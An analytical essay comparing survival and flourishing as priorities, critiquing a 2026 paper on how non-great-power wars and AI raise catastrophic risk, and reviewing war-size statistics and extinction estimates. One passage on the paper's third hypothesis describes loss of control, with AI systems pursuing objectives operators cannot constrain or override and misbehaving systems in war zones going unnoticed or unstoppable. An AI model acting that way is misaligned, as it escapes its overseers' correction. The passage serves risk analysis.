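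Manheim argued that researchers already have a good idea of the main extinction risks and of at least some ways to reduce them, if only by not causing them. They have no comparable starting point for improving the long-run future. The possible futures are open-ended, societies are too complex to predict over centuries, and there is little historical evidence of anyone deliberately steering a civilisation for that long. He added that most interventions would probably help in some plausible futures and do harm in others, and that nobody can say which futures are more likely. If so, an intervention could have a large actual effect but an expected effect close to zero. More money wouldn't help in such a case, which Kwa's hundredfold range doesn't cover.

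Five months later, the philosopher William MacAskill took the other side. He argued in *Introducing Better Futures* that helping humanity to flourish deserves roughly as much priority as helping it to survive, because flourishing is larger in scale and more neglected, though probably not more tractable. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to his essays, approximates the expected value of the future as the chance of survival times the value of the future if humanity survives. In his illustration, as reported in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, the chance of survival is 80% and the future after survival would achieve 10% of what is possible, so the expected value is 8%. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points, while perfecting the future would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

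By the ratio comparison, equal spending would favor work on flourishing if it were more than a thirty-sixth as tractable as work on survival, and its greater neglect lowers that threshold further. Manheim's claim that it is "significantly less tractable" is too imprecise to show whether it falls below the threshold. Even a tenfold gap would still favor work on flourishing, which is MacAskill's side of the argument. To win on these numbers, Manheim would need a claim much closer to saying that nobody can do anything predictable at all.

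The factor of 36 depends on absolute risk, which doesn't cancel here. The scale of the survival problem is the chance that humanity fails to survive, and the scale of the flourishing problem depends on the chance that it does. If the risk of not surviving were 2% instead of 20%, perfecting the future would be worth about 440 times as much as guaranteeing survival. People who disagree about the risk of extinction will therefore disagree about how tractable the rival cause needs to be.

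Several readers replied to Manheim by proposing ways to reach the goal. Tyler John suggested that people could build powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals, and that these agents would then determine the long-run future predictably. Derek Shiller suggested more generally that technology could help people design institutions that keep to their purposes for a very long time. Manheim answered John that giving powerful AI systems well-understood goals is the problem of AI alignment, which most people would class as closer to preventing an existential catastrophe. He added that powerful agents with simple goals would almost certainly cause human extinction. Nick Laing pointed to the abolition of slavery and women's suffrage as deliberate changes that lasted. But he noted that the campaigners had mostly worked for specific reforms in their own time, and he shared Manheim's doubts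 about less direct methods.

Maxime Riché argued that the contrast was confused, because work on AI alignment and AI governance serves both goals and the same intervention can't have two different tractabilities. But the framework's definition allows this, since one programme might remove 1% of the risk of extinction while closing 0.01% of the gap between a mediocre future and an excellent one.

The two sides mostly disagreed about which interventions belong on the list, as Plant's account of causes and solutions would predict. MacAskill accepts that the answer depends on this. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* concedes that the case for this kind of work "stands or falls" with how compelling the concrete actions are, and describes the ones it lists as potential actions at this stage. A funder undecided between the two causes would learn more from a study of whether three or four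 of those actions would help in most plausible futures than from a more precise estimate of the 36.

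## Wars that are not between great powers

Research on how advanced AI might lead to war deals almost entirely with great power conflict (GPC), war between the world's most powerful states, usually because war between nuclear-armed rivals seems the most likely kind to become a global catastrophe. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, written for donors, describes technology competition between great powers as a root driver of catastrophic risk. In August 2026, Kempkey and colleagues asked whether this focus leaves out something important. They studied non-great-power conflict (NGPC), which covers all other armed conflict: wars involving at most one great power, civil wars, proxy wars (in which outside powers back opposing sides) and conflicts with non-state groups such as insurgents.

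Wars that are not between great powers include those in which only one side is a great power, such as Russia's war against Ukraine.

### The claim and its threshold

The null hypothesis, the default claim against which the authors look for evidence, is that NGPC is much less important than GPC as a source of catastrophic risk in an era of increasingly capable AI. The alternative is that NGPC comes within an order of magnitude of GPC, so that it is at least a tenth as important. Kempkey and colleagues divide the question into three hypotheses:

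- H1: NGPC makes GPC more likely.
- H2: NGPC makes catastrophic terrorist attacks more frequent, more successful or more severe, and so raises the harm to expect from them.
- H3: NGPC also raises the harm to expect from loss of control, which occurs when AI systems pursue objectives their operators can't reliably predict, constrain or override.

They find the null "poorly supported" for H1 and H2, and treat H3 as a priority for further work. They explain that the factor of ten is the decision threshold that motivated the inquiry, not one of its results. They don't estimate the risk of GPC, so their call for further work, at least on tractability, doesn't rest on the ratio that the threshold concerns.

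For H1, we can compare NGPC with GPC without estimating absolute risk. Suppose that a share s of the total risk of GPC exists only because of NGPC. A great power war does about the same damage however it begins, so the importance of NGPC through H1, divided by the importance of GPC, is s. The total risk cancels, as it did in the comparison of problems A and B. NGPC therefore passes the threshold through H1 alone if it is responsible for at least 10% of the risk of GPC. A share that large is plausible, given that the First World War began as a regional conflict, but the paper's method can't confirm it because it doesn't estimate the size of effects.

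### How many such conflicts there are

Kempkey and colleagues cite 61 active state-based conflicts (those with a government on at least one side) in 2024, the most since the data begin in 1946. The figure comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2025), which counted 65 for 2025 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). The increase may not be four, because Rustad (2026), using the same data in *Conflict Trends*, puts 65 at six more than any earlier year. That implies a previous peak of 59, so the programme has probably revised its figure for 2024.

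Conflicts between states rose faster, from two in 2023 to eight in 2025. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute where Rustad works, lists conflicts between Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Thailand and Cambodia, along with several confrontations involving Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States.

These totals don't count the chances for a great power war to start. Only 13 of the 65 conflicts caused at least 1,000 battle-related deaths during the year. Many also overlap. Homeland Security Newswire's *Conflicts Between States Highest Level Since World War II* reports that the 65 took place in 35 countries, with five each in Myanmar and Israel. The German broadcaster DW describes Israel fighting in Gaza, Syria and Lebanon, and against Iran and the Houthis in Yemen. Treating those as five independent chances of drawing in rival powers would overstate the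 risk.

### How the authors judge the evidence

Kempkey and colleagues first draw a causal model that connects NGPC to a catastrophe. They then turn it into a product of a few parameters where the evidence allows, and judge whether AI and NGPC would raise or lower each parameter. They base these judgements on published research, historical cases and reasoning about what more capable AI might change.

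The authors express their verdicts with the probability yardstick used by British intelligence analysts, which assigns probability ranges to phrases. A "realistic possibility" is roughly 40% to 50%, "likely or probable" is 55% to 75%, and "highly likely" is 80% to 90%. Analysts designed the yardstick for events that either happen or don't. When the authors call an increase in some parameter "highly likely", they mean only that the parameter will probably rise, whether by 1% or tenfold. They warn readers about this. A smaller problem is that many of their verdicts on H1 use the phrase "somewhat likely", which isn't on the yardstick and so has no defined range.

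### Two models of escalation

H1 has two models. Model A describes a particular conflict that draws in great powers on opposing sides and then gets out of hand:

P(GPC | NGPC) = NGPC rate × great power involvement rate × escalation rate × (1 − de-escalation rate).

The NGPC rate covers only conflicts where geography, resources, alliances or an old rivalry make great power involvement plausible. Involvement means that great powers support opposing sides, for example with arms or advisers. Escalation means pressure towards direct fighting between the great powers, and the de-escalation rate is the chance that diplomacy or restraint relieves that pressure.

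The paper puts no numbers into the formula. The numbers in this table are invented, except for a figure in two rows that the authors mention when they define the parameters.

| Case | Relevant wars a year | Involvement | Escalation | De-escalation fails | Great power wars a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| De-escalation success falls from 90% to 80% | 2 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
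| Involvement of 75% | 2 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Escalation rate of 41.4% | 2 | 0.25 | 0.414 | 0.1 | 0.021 |

Under the starting assumptions, smaller wars lead to one great power war every thousand years on average. If the success rate of de-escalation falls from 90% to 80%, they lead to two, because de-escalation fails twice as often.

The 75% comes from research on alliances, which finds that states honour specific military commitments about three quarters of the time, but only 23% to 30% of treaty obligations when these are counted more loosely. The 41.4% comes from Paul Huth's study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed to defending an ally, and is the share in which the commitment failed to stop the adversary from escalating. This is a rate of failed deterrence, and because an adversary can attack the ally without fighting the great power, it is far too high to use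 as a rate of great power war. Using it that way makes the answer about twenty times larger.

The formula is also mislabeled as a probability conditional on NGPC. Its first factor is a number of wars per year, so the product is a frequency. Without that factor, the product is the probability that one relevant war leads to GPC, which is 0.25 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. H1 is about the frequency, which would double if the number of relevant wars doubled, while this probability would stay the same.

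The factors may not be independent either. Kempkey and colleagues note that states often use proxies to avoid fighting each other. Russia pursued its aims in the Donbas through proxies from 2014 to 2022 without a direct clash with NATO, and tension rose sharply only when it abandoned that approach and invaded. Suppose AI makes covert support so cheap that great power involvement rises from 25% to 50% of relevant wars, but all the new cases are deniable and escalate 0.2% of the time instead of 2%. Multiplying by the higher involvement rate alone would double the frequency from 0.001 to 0.002, but the correct figure is 0.0011, an increase of 10%.

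Model B concerns the general state of relations between great powers:

P(GPC | NGPC) = NGPC instability effect × baseline great power crisis rate × crisis-to-GPC escalation rate.

The instability effect is a multiplier. A value of 1 means that smaller wars make no difference, and a value above 1 means that they make crises between great powers more frequent or more dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without NGPC great powers would have 0.2 crises a year and 2% of crises would end in war. That gives 0.004 wars a year, and a multiplier of 1.25 raises this to 0.005. Only the additional 0.001 is due to NGPC, so attributing all 0.005 to it would overstate its contribution fivefold.

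If m is the multiplier, the share of the risk due to smaller wars is (m − 1)/m, here 20%. A modest effect would be enough to reach the 10% threshold, since that requires an m of only about 1.11, but it would be hard to measure. The baseline should be the crisis rate in a world without smaller wars, and no such world has existed since records began. The paper suggests calibrating the baseline from historical data on crises, but those data already include whatever effect smaller wars had.

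Model A's output can also be compared with the direct harm of war, which Kempkey and colleagues set aside as a background assumption because historians have already measured it well. Organised violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025, by Uppsala University's count. If a great power war killed 100 million people, a frequency of 0.001 a year would amount to 100,000 expected deaths a year, less than half the 2025 toll. On these numbers, the harm the paper leaves out is larger than the harm it analyses. A funder concerned mainly with human extinction would weigh the two differently.

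### Proxy wars and the Cold War record

An NGPC can most directly become a GPC through a proxy war that escalates. Kempkey and colleagues identify three current dangers. A clash between Chinese and Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea could trigger the defence treaty between the Philippines and the United States. India and Pakistan are now backed by opposing great powers for the first time. At least six outside states support factions in Sudan's civil war, and a Russian naval base there would bring Russian and American ships close together in the Red Sea.

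The main objection to this route is that the Cold War included dozens of proxy conflicts, and none of them became a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The authors reply that this record is compatible with frequent escalation, as long as the superpowers nearly always stepped back. They think the pressure was high. During the Yom Kippur War of 1973, American forces went to the alert level DEFCON 3. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week. At Malmstrom Air Force Base, a rushed alert once left a single missile crew physically able, though not authorised, to launch. The authors conclude that Cold War peace reflected "successful, and sometimes barely successful" management of a continuously high risk.

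Only some of this evidence bears on proxy wars. The false alarms and the Malmstrom episode show that nuclear forces were prone to accidents, and those accidents would have been dangerous even if the superpowers had backed nobody in Angola. The 1973 alert is more relevant because it arose from a regional war in which the superpowers backed opposite sides.

The record can help us estimate only how often proxy wars lead to direct fighting between great powers, not how often they come close or how often de-escalation then fails. Suppose 2% of proxy wars with great powers on both sides came close to direct fighting, and de-escalation failed in 10% of those cases. Then 1 in 500 would lead to direct fighting. The rate would be the same if 0.4% came close and de-escalation failed half the time. If AI lowered the success rate of de-escalation by ten percentage points, the risk would double in the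 first case but rise by only a fifth in the second. How much AI matters therefore depends on whether great powers avoided direct fighting because they de-escalated well or because they rarely came close, and we can't tell which from a record of zero cases.

That no proxy war has become a superpower war is fairly weak evidence that the risk is low. If there were 50 proxy wars and each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of becoming a superpower war, the chance of seeing none would be 97.5%. With a 1% chance each, it would still be 61%. Seeing none would be surprising only if each had around a 5% chance, which would make the probability 8%.

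The number of proxy wars that became great power wars may not be zero, because American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea. The paper describes that war as the closest call and says that it ended in an armistice "rather than great-power conflict", which is true only if China was not yet a great power. If it was, one proxy war in about fifty became a great power war. That rate of 2% is forty times the 1 in 2,000 in the starting example, so whether China counts as a great power makes a larger difference than any of the changes in the table.

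Kempkey and colleagues call the Cold War the only closed record available, although they also cite the First World War as a regional conflict that spread. Including earlier periods would strengthen H1, but it would require counting every regional conflict that might have spread. Working backwards from great power wars would find a smaller war nearly every time and leave out every small war that did not lead to a larger one.

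The paper's main concern is that AI could remove the conditions that made the Cold War manageable. Leaders had hours in which to decide and communication channels developed over decades of crises. Patrons controlled their proxies loosely, so a proxy's action did not automatically commit its patron. Each side recognised the other's nuclear red lines. With AI, an autonomous weapon might attack a great power's forces by mistake, faster systems might leave less time for judgement, and fabricated videos might confuse communication during a crisis. On the other hand, AI could improve early warning. The paper judges it somewhat likely that AI raises the probability of great power conflict in this way, though the increase may be small.

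### Slower routes to great power war

Model B covers gradual effects, such as the way smaller wars rearrange alliances. Three military governments in the Sahel expelled French forces and turned to Russian paramilitaries. Armenia moved towards the West after Azerbaijan's military operation in 2023, when Russia was preoccupied with Ukraine. A new patron's promises are untested, so rivals may be tempted to test them, although realignment could also produce clearer spheres of influence.

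Local wars may also lead other states to regard autonomous weapons and fabricated media as normal, if the states that use them face no penalty. There is less evidence about how these practices affect great powers than about how they affect local wars. Kempkey and colleagues report that 75% of UN peacekeepers say disinformation affects their safety, and they cite research that links disinformation to polarisation and terrorism within countries. They extend these findings to relations between great powers, with some support from work on deepfakes in international crises. But governments, unlike most people in a conflict zone, have intelligence services that can check a video.

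Smaller wars may also weaken deterrence by using up weapons. X-Risk Daily (2026), an automated news digest, reported that in May 2026 the United States paused a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan because it was worried about its own munitions stocks during the conflict with Iran. If the report is accurate, the pause is a good example of Model B, and stockpiles are much easier to measure than trust.

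Wars that are not between great powers can also add to catastrophic risk through weapons development. Kempkey and colleagues consider it close to certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. Ukraine's army uses machine vision that flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share battlefield lessons with one another.

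It is much less clear whether this makes great power war more likely. Leaders who believed that AI favoured the attacker would have a reason to strike first, and past arms races between established rivals correlate with a much higher probability of war. But cheap drones in Ukraine have inflicted heavy losses on massed armoured attacks, which favours the defender. Much of the spending may also be ordinary modernisation that would have happened anyway. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI) would struggle to deliver easy victories, because opposing militaries adapt. If policymakers agreed, they would have little reason to race for AGI or to start a preventive war over it. The paper calls an increase in the probability of great power conflict plausible but uncertain, and possibly modest.

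### Terrorism and loss of control

For catastrophic terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues multiply the rate of attempts by their success rate and by the severity of a successful attack. National security analysts often use a similar product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) applies to AI risks. Kempkey and colleagues assess three ways in which NGPC might raise these parameters as AI advances. Their percentages would again describe how confident they are that a parameter rises, not how much it rises.

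| Route | More attempts | More successes | Greater severity | Authors' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and weapons spread from conflict zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps individuals plan attacks | Likely or probable | Likely or probable | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups coordinate | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

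Overall, they think it "likely or probable" that more non-great power conflict would increase the expected harm. The strongest argument is that fighters bring home practical experience that no manual or AI model supplies. So far, however, human skill has spread rather than AI capability. They note that drone attacks by Mexican cartels had already multiplied before reports that cartel members had gone to Ukraine for training, so the training can't explain that growth.

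Most of their evidence also concerns ordinary terrorism. About 98% of deaths from terrorism occur in countries in conflict, but nearly all attacks there are far below catastrophic scale, and groups that depend on a local population have reason to avoid indiscriminate killing. The authors also say that advances in AI are the main driver of better planning and coordination and that NGPC only amplifies them, so a funder interested in NGPC should count only the amplification.

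H3 is the most speculative hypothesis. Kempkey and colleagues assess it by asking how plausible each mechanism is, whether wars that are not between great powers contribute anything beyond what great power wars do, and how bad the result would be. They don't build a formula because the numbers would be falsely precise. A government under attack might deploy an AI system before testing it properly. A state worn down by a long war might let AI take over administrative or intelligence work, and give it access to sensitive information and the authority to act. In a war zone, outsiders might not notice that a system was misbehaving, and might have no safe way to shut it down if they did.

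These mechanisms all work only if safety measures reduce speed or capability. But a commander who wants reliable weapons might refuse to use an unpredictable system, in which case war would make deployment more cautious. It is also unclear whether wars that are not between great powers would add much to the pressure that ordinary commercial and military competition already creates.

### Variables that appear on several routes

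Kempkey and colleagues identify five variables that recur across the routes, and regard finding them as one of the paper's main contributions.

| Variable | Effect within a particular conflict (Model A) | Effect on great power relations (Model B) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the information environment | Poor information makes it harder to negotiate a way out | Disinformation erodes trust |
| Compression of decision times | Incidents escalate before people can intervene | Crises move faster than diplomacy |
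| Great power threat perception | Fear of a rival's gains leads a power to intervene | Tension stays high between crises |
| Capability diffusion | Better-armed groups create conflicts that attract great powers | Technology from war zones shifts the military balance |
| Norm erosion | States intervene and use force more readily | Crises start and escalate more easily |

They reason that changing a shared variable affects several dangers at once, which makes it a better target, other things being equal. The abstract omits that qualification and calls the five variables the highest-priority targets for investigation and intervention. The qualification matters because the value of working on a variable is the benefit of changing it by some amount, times the amount of change that a dollar buys, and the number of routes on which the variable appears affects only the benefit. Suppose $1 million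 could improve one variable by 0.1% or another by 2%, and the first lies on five equally important routes while the second lies on one. Spending the money on the second would do four times as much good.

Shared variables may tend to be harder to change. "Threat perception" recurs because it is broad enough to feature in almost any explanation of war, but that breadth also means nobody can reduce it directly. Norm erosion is similarly hard to change. Global Challenges Foundation (2025) reports that a UN expert group on autonomous weapons has met periodically since 2017 without producing a binding agreement. More than 50 states have endorsed a political declaration on military AI, but it is voluntary and carries no penalties.

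Capability diffusion looks more hopeful on one account. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) thinks AI developers could prevent or mitigate most of the security risks it describes from civilian AI if they systematically used responsible practices. A tractability estimate would have to include the chance of persuading developers to do this, including those who release powerful models for anyone to download.

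A change that reduces risk by one route can increase it by another. Better tools for tracing attacks would reduce disinformation and might build trust. But they would also make it harder for a state to deny its involvement in a proxy war, and the authors say such deniability may help keep these wars from escalating.

### Whether the conclusion follows

The verdicts cover only the direction of an effect, so they can't establish whether NGPC passes the threshold, which is about size. In Model B, multipliers of 1.01 and 1.5 would both count as an increase. At 1.01, NGPC accounts for 1% of the risk of GPC and the null is true as far as H1 goes, but at 1.5 it accounts for a third and the null is false. Finding the null "poorly supported" on such evidence therefore means only that mechanisms exist. The method could have favoured the null only if every mechanism had looked negligible.

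Mechanisms are easy to find. Financial crises, for example, can bring nationalist governments to power and raise tension between great powers, they weaken states in which terrorists might then operate, and they might lead governments to replace officials with untested AI to save money. These mechanisms cover all three hypotheses, and a diligent researcher could support each step with historical cases. If such a search succeeds for 95% of topics that pass the threshold and 80% of those that don't, a successful search raises a topic's chance of passing from 20% to only 23%. This may be too harsh on Kempkey and colleagues, whose evidence for some steps is better than merely plausible, but finding mechanisms is weak evidence in any paper that argues this way.

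All the verdicts are also conditional on sufficiently capable AI systems reaching smaller states and non-state groups, and the authors don't forecast whether or when that will happen. If there is a 50% chance that it does, a conditional verdict of "likely" (55% to 75%) becomes roughly 28% to 38%. Opinions differ on how far AI will spread. FAS's *Converging Risks* describes a view of AI as a "normal technology", in which uneven diffusion and the spread of capability to more actors are among the main dangers. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, an opinion piece, describes agreements to put the AI of seven American companies on the Pentagon's classified networks, and argues that a foreign military client would have much weaker protections than an American company. If the best systems remain tied this closely to one government, smaller powers may be left with older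 or less dependable ones, although freely downloadable models give them more access.

The overall case may count some of the same risk twice. The spread of military AI appears in the arguments about both arms races and terrorism, so two favourable verdicts may reflect a single trend. The paper acknowledges this, and adds that the separate verdicts would be too low if the routes reinforce each other. It doesn't try to determine which effect is larger.

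The claim of neglect needs similar care. Few people study how NGPC and AI together might cause a global catastrophe, but governments, the UN and an academic discipline already work on preventing and ending wars. Comparing the harm from all such wars with the effort spent on that one question would use a broader problem to measure scale than to measure neglectedness. Neglect can also disappear quickly. In September 2021, *Great power conflict*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that its author no longer endorses, reported finding "almost nothing written" on how AI might cause a great power war. Five years later, AI's role in great power war is supposedly crowding out other subjects.

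Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the burden of argument should shift towards those who hold the null hypothesis that smaller wars contribute little to catastrophic risk. They are right that the field has mostly taken the gap for granted, and anyone who defends the null now has specific mechanisms to rebut, so the conclusion is partly fair among researchers. No published reply seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

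A funder can decline to fund research on NGPC without accepting the null hypothesis, as long as there is a better use for the money. Advocates of financial stability, or of any other topic with plausible links to catastrophe, could claim the same shift in the burden of proof, and a funder can't investigate everything that nobody has refuted. Grant applicants still have to explain why NGPC should be funded before those other topics.

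### What a tractability study would have to find out

The paper contains few remedies. Kempkey and colleagues suggest managing specific conflicts to reduce the risk in Model A, and arms control, alliance management and technology governance to reduce it in Model B. Those are whole fields of policy, and a funder needs something narrower. A useful study would have to answer at least these questions:

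- What could someone do, and who would have to agree? Examples might be a direct line between American and Russian naval commanders in the Red Sea, or a rule that keeps autonomous weapons away from another great power's forces.
- How far would it change a parameter? In the starting example, raising the success of de-escalation from 90% to 95% would halve the frequency of great power wars, from 0.001 to 0.0005 a year. The study would need some reason to expect five points and not a twentieth of a point.
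- What would a private grant add to the work of governments, which control nearly all the relevant decisions and have much larger budgets?
- Would the same money do more good if it went directly to relations between great powers? A reliable line between Washington and Beijing would help in a crisis over the Philippines and also in one that had nothing to do with a smaller war.
- Would the remedy still be worthwhile if capable AI spread slowly, and would it come in time if AI spread fast?
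- Could anyone tell whether it had worked? Great power wars are too rare to count, so the study would need something more frequent to measure, such as how quickly rival forces resolve dangerous encounters.

The last question concerns research tractability, and the answer might be discouraging even if good remedies exist.

A first attempt needn't take much work. Kempkey and colleagues cite research finding that about 5% of pairs of states account for a disproportionate share of international conflict, and they recommend evaluating Model A for particular pairs. A researcher could take the South China Sea, India and Pakistan, and Sudan, and ask specialists on each whether they can name a step that nobody is taking. The choice of cases would affect the result. Kempkey and colleagues consider the South China Sea the most acute, but specialists in great power war already study it closely because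 China and the United States might fight there. Sudan probably gets much less of their attention, but its connection to a great power war is also weaker.

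## What war statistics can estimate and predict

Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate how likely a great power war is or which of today's smaller wars is most likely to grow. Other researchers have tried to answer similar questions using records of past wars. Their track record is a direct test of how tractable this research is.

### Heavy tails

A quantity has a heavy-tailed distribution if extreme values are rare but common enough to dominate the total. Human height doesn't have one, since nobody is ten times taller than average. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) describes an imaginary America where the average height is still 1.7 metres but heights follow a power law, which is a heavy-tailed distribution. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.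 If you measured these people one at a time, the average could stay low for a long time and then jump when you reached a giant.

Wars vary in size in much the same way. The median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of mathematical weather forecasting, proposed in the mid-20th century that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that new wars begin at random, at a constant average rate. Clauset tested both claims on the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle, and found that both fit. For wars with at least 7,061 deaths, his estimates imply that

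P(a war kills more than x people) ∝ x^(−0.53).

Making x ten times larger multiplies this probability by 10^(−0.53), or about 0.3. So about three in ten wars that kill 10,000 people go on to kill 100,000, and about three in ten of those kill a million. A distribution with a tail this heavy has no finite average, so a single large war can still change the recorded average substantially, no matter how many wars are already in the data.

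### The chance of another world war

Richardson's two rules make up a stationary model, one in which the process that produces wars never changes. Clauset uses this model to estimate a 43% chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in the next 100 years. Simple counting gives nearly the same answer. One of the 95 wars was that deadly, and a new war began every 1.91 years on average, or about 52 a century. The chance that at least one of 52 wars is that deadly is 1 − (94/95)^52, or about 42%.

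The count also provides little evidence. If an event has happened once in 181 years, a standard 95% confidence interval for its frequency runs from about once in 7,000 years to once in 32, so the chance of another such war within a century could be anywhere from 1% to 95%, even if the model is right.

By Clauset's test, the "long peace" since 1945 is not unusual, though many scholars think the smaller number of large wars shows that the process changed. Clauset counts a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle. On average, one began every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939, but only every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To check whether chance could explain the difference, he simulated alternative histories, keeping each war's starting date but drawing its size at random from the historical record. The probability of a 64-year period with five or fewer large wars, like the one after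 1940, was 62%.

He then extended the simulations into the future and found that the lower rate of large wars would have to continue for about another 100 years before it became statistically distinguishable from chance. Even if there were no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

Clauset thinks his results rule out a dramatic change in the risk of large wars but not a smaller one. A funder can't learn from the number of large wars whether trade or nuclear deterrence has modestly reduced the risk, and better statistical methods won't help much because there are so few wars to count.

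### How small wars become large

A war can become large because the fighting is intense from the start, lasts a long time, or escalates. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines which of these matters most, using yearly estimates of battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. The data cover 299 periods of continuous fighting in civil wars and 22 in wars fought between states or outside a state's own territory.

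For each pair of consecutive years, they calculated an escalation factor, λ = x(t+1)/x(t), where x(t) is the number of battle deaths in year t. If deaths rise from 1,000 to 3,000, λ is 3. In civil wars, 44% of the factors were exactly 1, partly because the data often divide a multi-year total evenly across the years. Among the remaining factors, large increases were about as common as large decreases. Each additional year of war brought a 10% risk that deaths would roughly double and a 1% risk that they would increase tenfold or more.

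The team then simulated civil wars. For each one, they drew a duration and a first-year death toll from the historical record, and multiplied the toll by a randomly drawn escalation factor each year. They also ran a model without escalation, in which annual deaths stayed at the first year's level. That model produced too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths, while the model with escalation matched the whole range of sizes.

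The evidence on wars between states is less direct. Because only 18 of these wars had usable data on yearly changes, the team borrowed the escalation factors from civil wars and tested the results against the 95 wars since 1823. To get a good match, they had to multiply first-year deaths by 20 and apply two escalation factors per year instead of one. A model without escalation didn't produce large enough wars. But other versions with escalation also fit, so the match doesn't show how fast wars between states escalate.

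Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tend to become less intense, but large wars between states do not. Clauset and colleagues suggest that states can keep escalating because they can raise taxes, conscript soldiers and bring in allies.

These results are a good reason not to dismiss a war just because few people have died in it so far. If the 65 conflicts active in 2025 behaved like those in the data, deaths would increase tenfold in about two of them every three years. But many of those increases would be from 30 deaths to 300, and the chance of a tenfold increase in any particular conflict would be very small. Small wars could therefore matter a great deal as a group without anyone knowing which of them to work on.

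The model also tracks only how many people die, not who is fighting, so it can't estimate the rate at which proxy wars turn into direct fighting between great powers. Clauset and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that foreign support may weaken the tendency of large civil wars to subside. They cite American aid to Afghan rebels in the 1980s and the Greek civil war, which killed 154,000 people in battle in a country of 7.4 million.

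Forecasts of a war's death toll span a very wide range even if the model of escalation is correct. For a hypothetical civil war starting in 2025, the most likely toll is around 10,000 battle deaths in the United States or Nigeria and 50,000 in China or India. But for each country, most of the probability is spread between 1,000 and 1,000,000 deaths.

### Estimating the risk of extinction

Some authors have used war statistics to estimate the chance that a war kills everyone, which requires extrapolating far beyond the record. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Grilo 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that conflict killed about 1% of the world's population in the worst year between 1400 and 2000. Extinction would kill a share about 100 times as large.

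Grilo's data include civilian deaths but miss most early conflicts. He corrected for this using guesses by Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, about the share of deaths the records capture. Brecke put that share at about 4% in 1400 and 90% in 1900, but warned that his guesses were "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Grilo then fitted 111 types of probability distribution to the worst tenth of years, and separately fitted power laws to larger and smaller sets of the worst years. The annual figures below are his, and the figures per century follow from them.

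| Method | Chance of extinction per year | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the 111 types | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the 111 types | 0.59% | 45% |
| Generalised Pareto, a flexible relative of the power law | 0.035% | 3.4% |
| Power law, worst 48% of years | about 0.012% | 1.2% |
| Power law, years in which over 0.1% of people died | about 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Power law, worst 32 years | 1 in 110 billion | 1 in 1.1 billion |

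A few of the distributions give an annual risk of 5% or more. Grilo rejects these because humanity would almost certainly not have survived the past 600 years at that level of risk. He trusts the bottom row most because the worst years should be the most informative about even worse ones, and he considers 32 years a large enough sample.

But the 32 years are probably not independent pieces of evidence. With Brecke's correction, a rough guess about missing records, the deadliest years fall in the first half of the 17th century, which Grilo attributes to the Thirty Years' War. Without it, they fall in the two world wars. Either way, many of the 32 years probably come from the same few wars. The frequency of worse years starts to drop steeply when about 0.1% of people die in a year. Grilo explains the drop by the fact that deaths can't exceed the world's population, but 0.1% is only a thousandth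 of that limit.

Grilo had used this approach in an earlier post, *Can a war cause human extinction?*, taking combatant deaths since 1816 to estimate an annual risk of 6.36 × 10^(−14), or about 1 in 16 trillion. In the discussion under that post, Stephen Clare, who had used a power law to estimate a 0.95% risk from 2023 to 2099, accepted that his own figure was too high but thought Grilo's was far too low. He objected that years within the same war are not independent, and that globalisation and new weapons have changed how large a war can become. He also doubted that any reasonable amount of evidence could overcome a starting estimate so close to zero.

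Grilo replied that fitting a power law to whole wars gives nearly the same risk as fitting it to years. He saw no clear trend since 1400 in the share of people killed, and said the figure was a starting point, not his final estimate. Another reader pointed out that applying the same method to two centuries of asteroid deaths would make an impact that killed a billion people look practically impossible. Grilo answered that recorded war deaths come much closer to extinction than recorded asteroid deaths do, so the extrapolation is shorter.

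Ryan Greenblatt raised probably the strongest objection, about how to combine the distributions. The 100 best-fitting distributions have a median annual risk of 6.36 × 10^(−14) but a mean of 0.132%. Grilo prefers the median because a few high estimates can dominate the mean. However, at most one of the distributions can be correct, so the overall risk should be an average of their estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be correct. A power law fitted to these data gives an annual risk of 0.0122%. Even if it had only a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, it would contribute about 1,900 times as much risk as Grilo's preferred total, and two centuries of data are not enough to be that sure of a distribution's shape.

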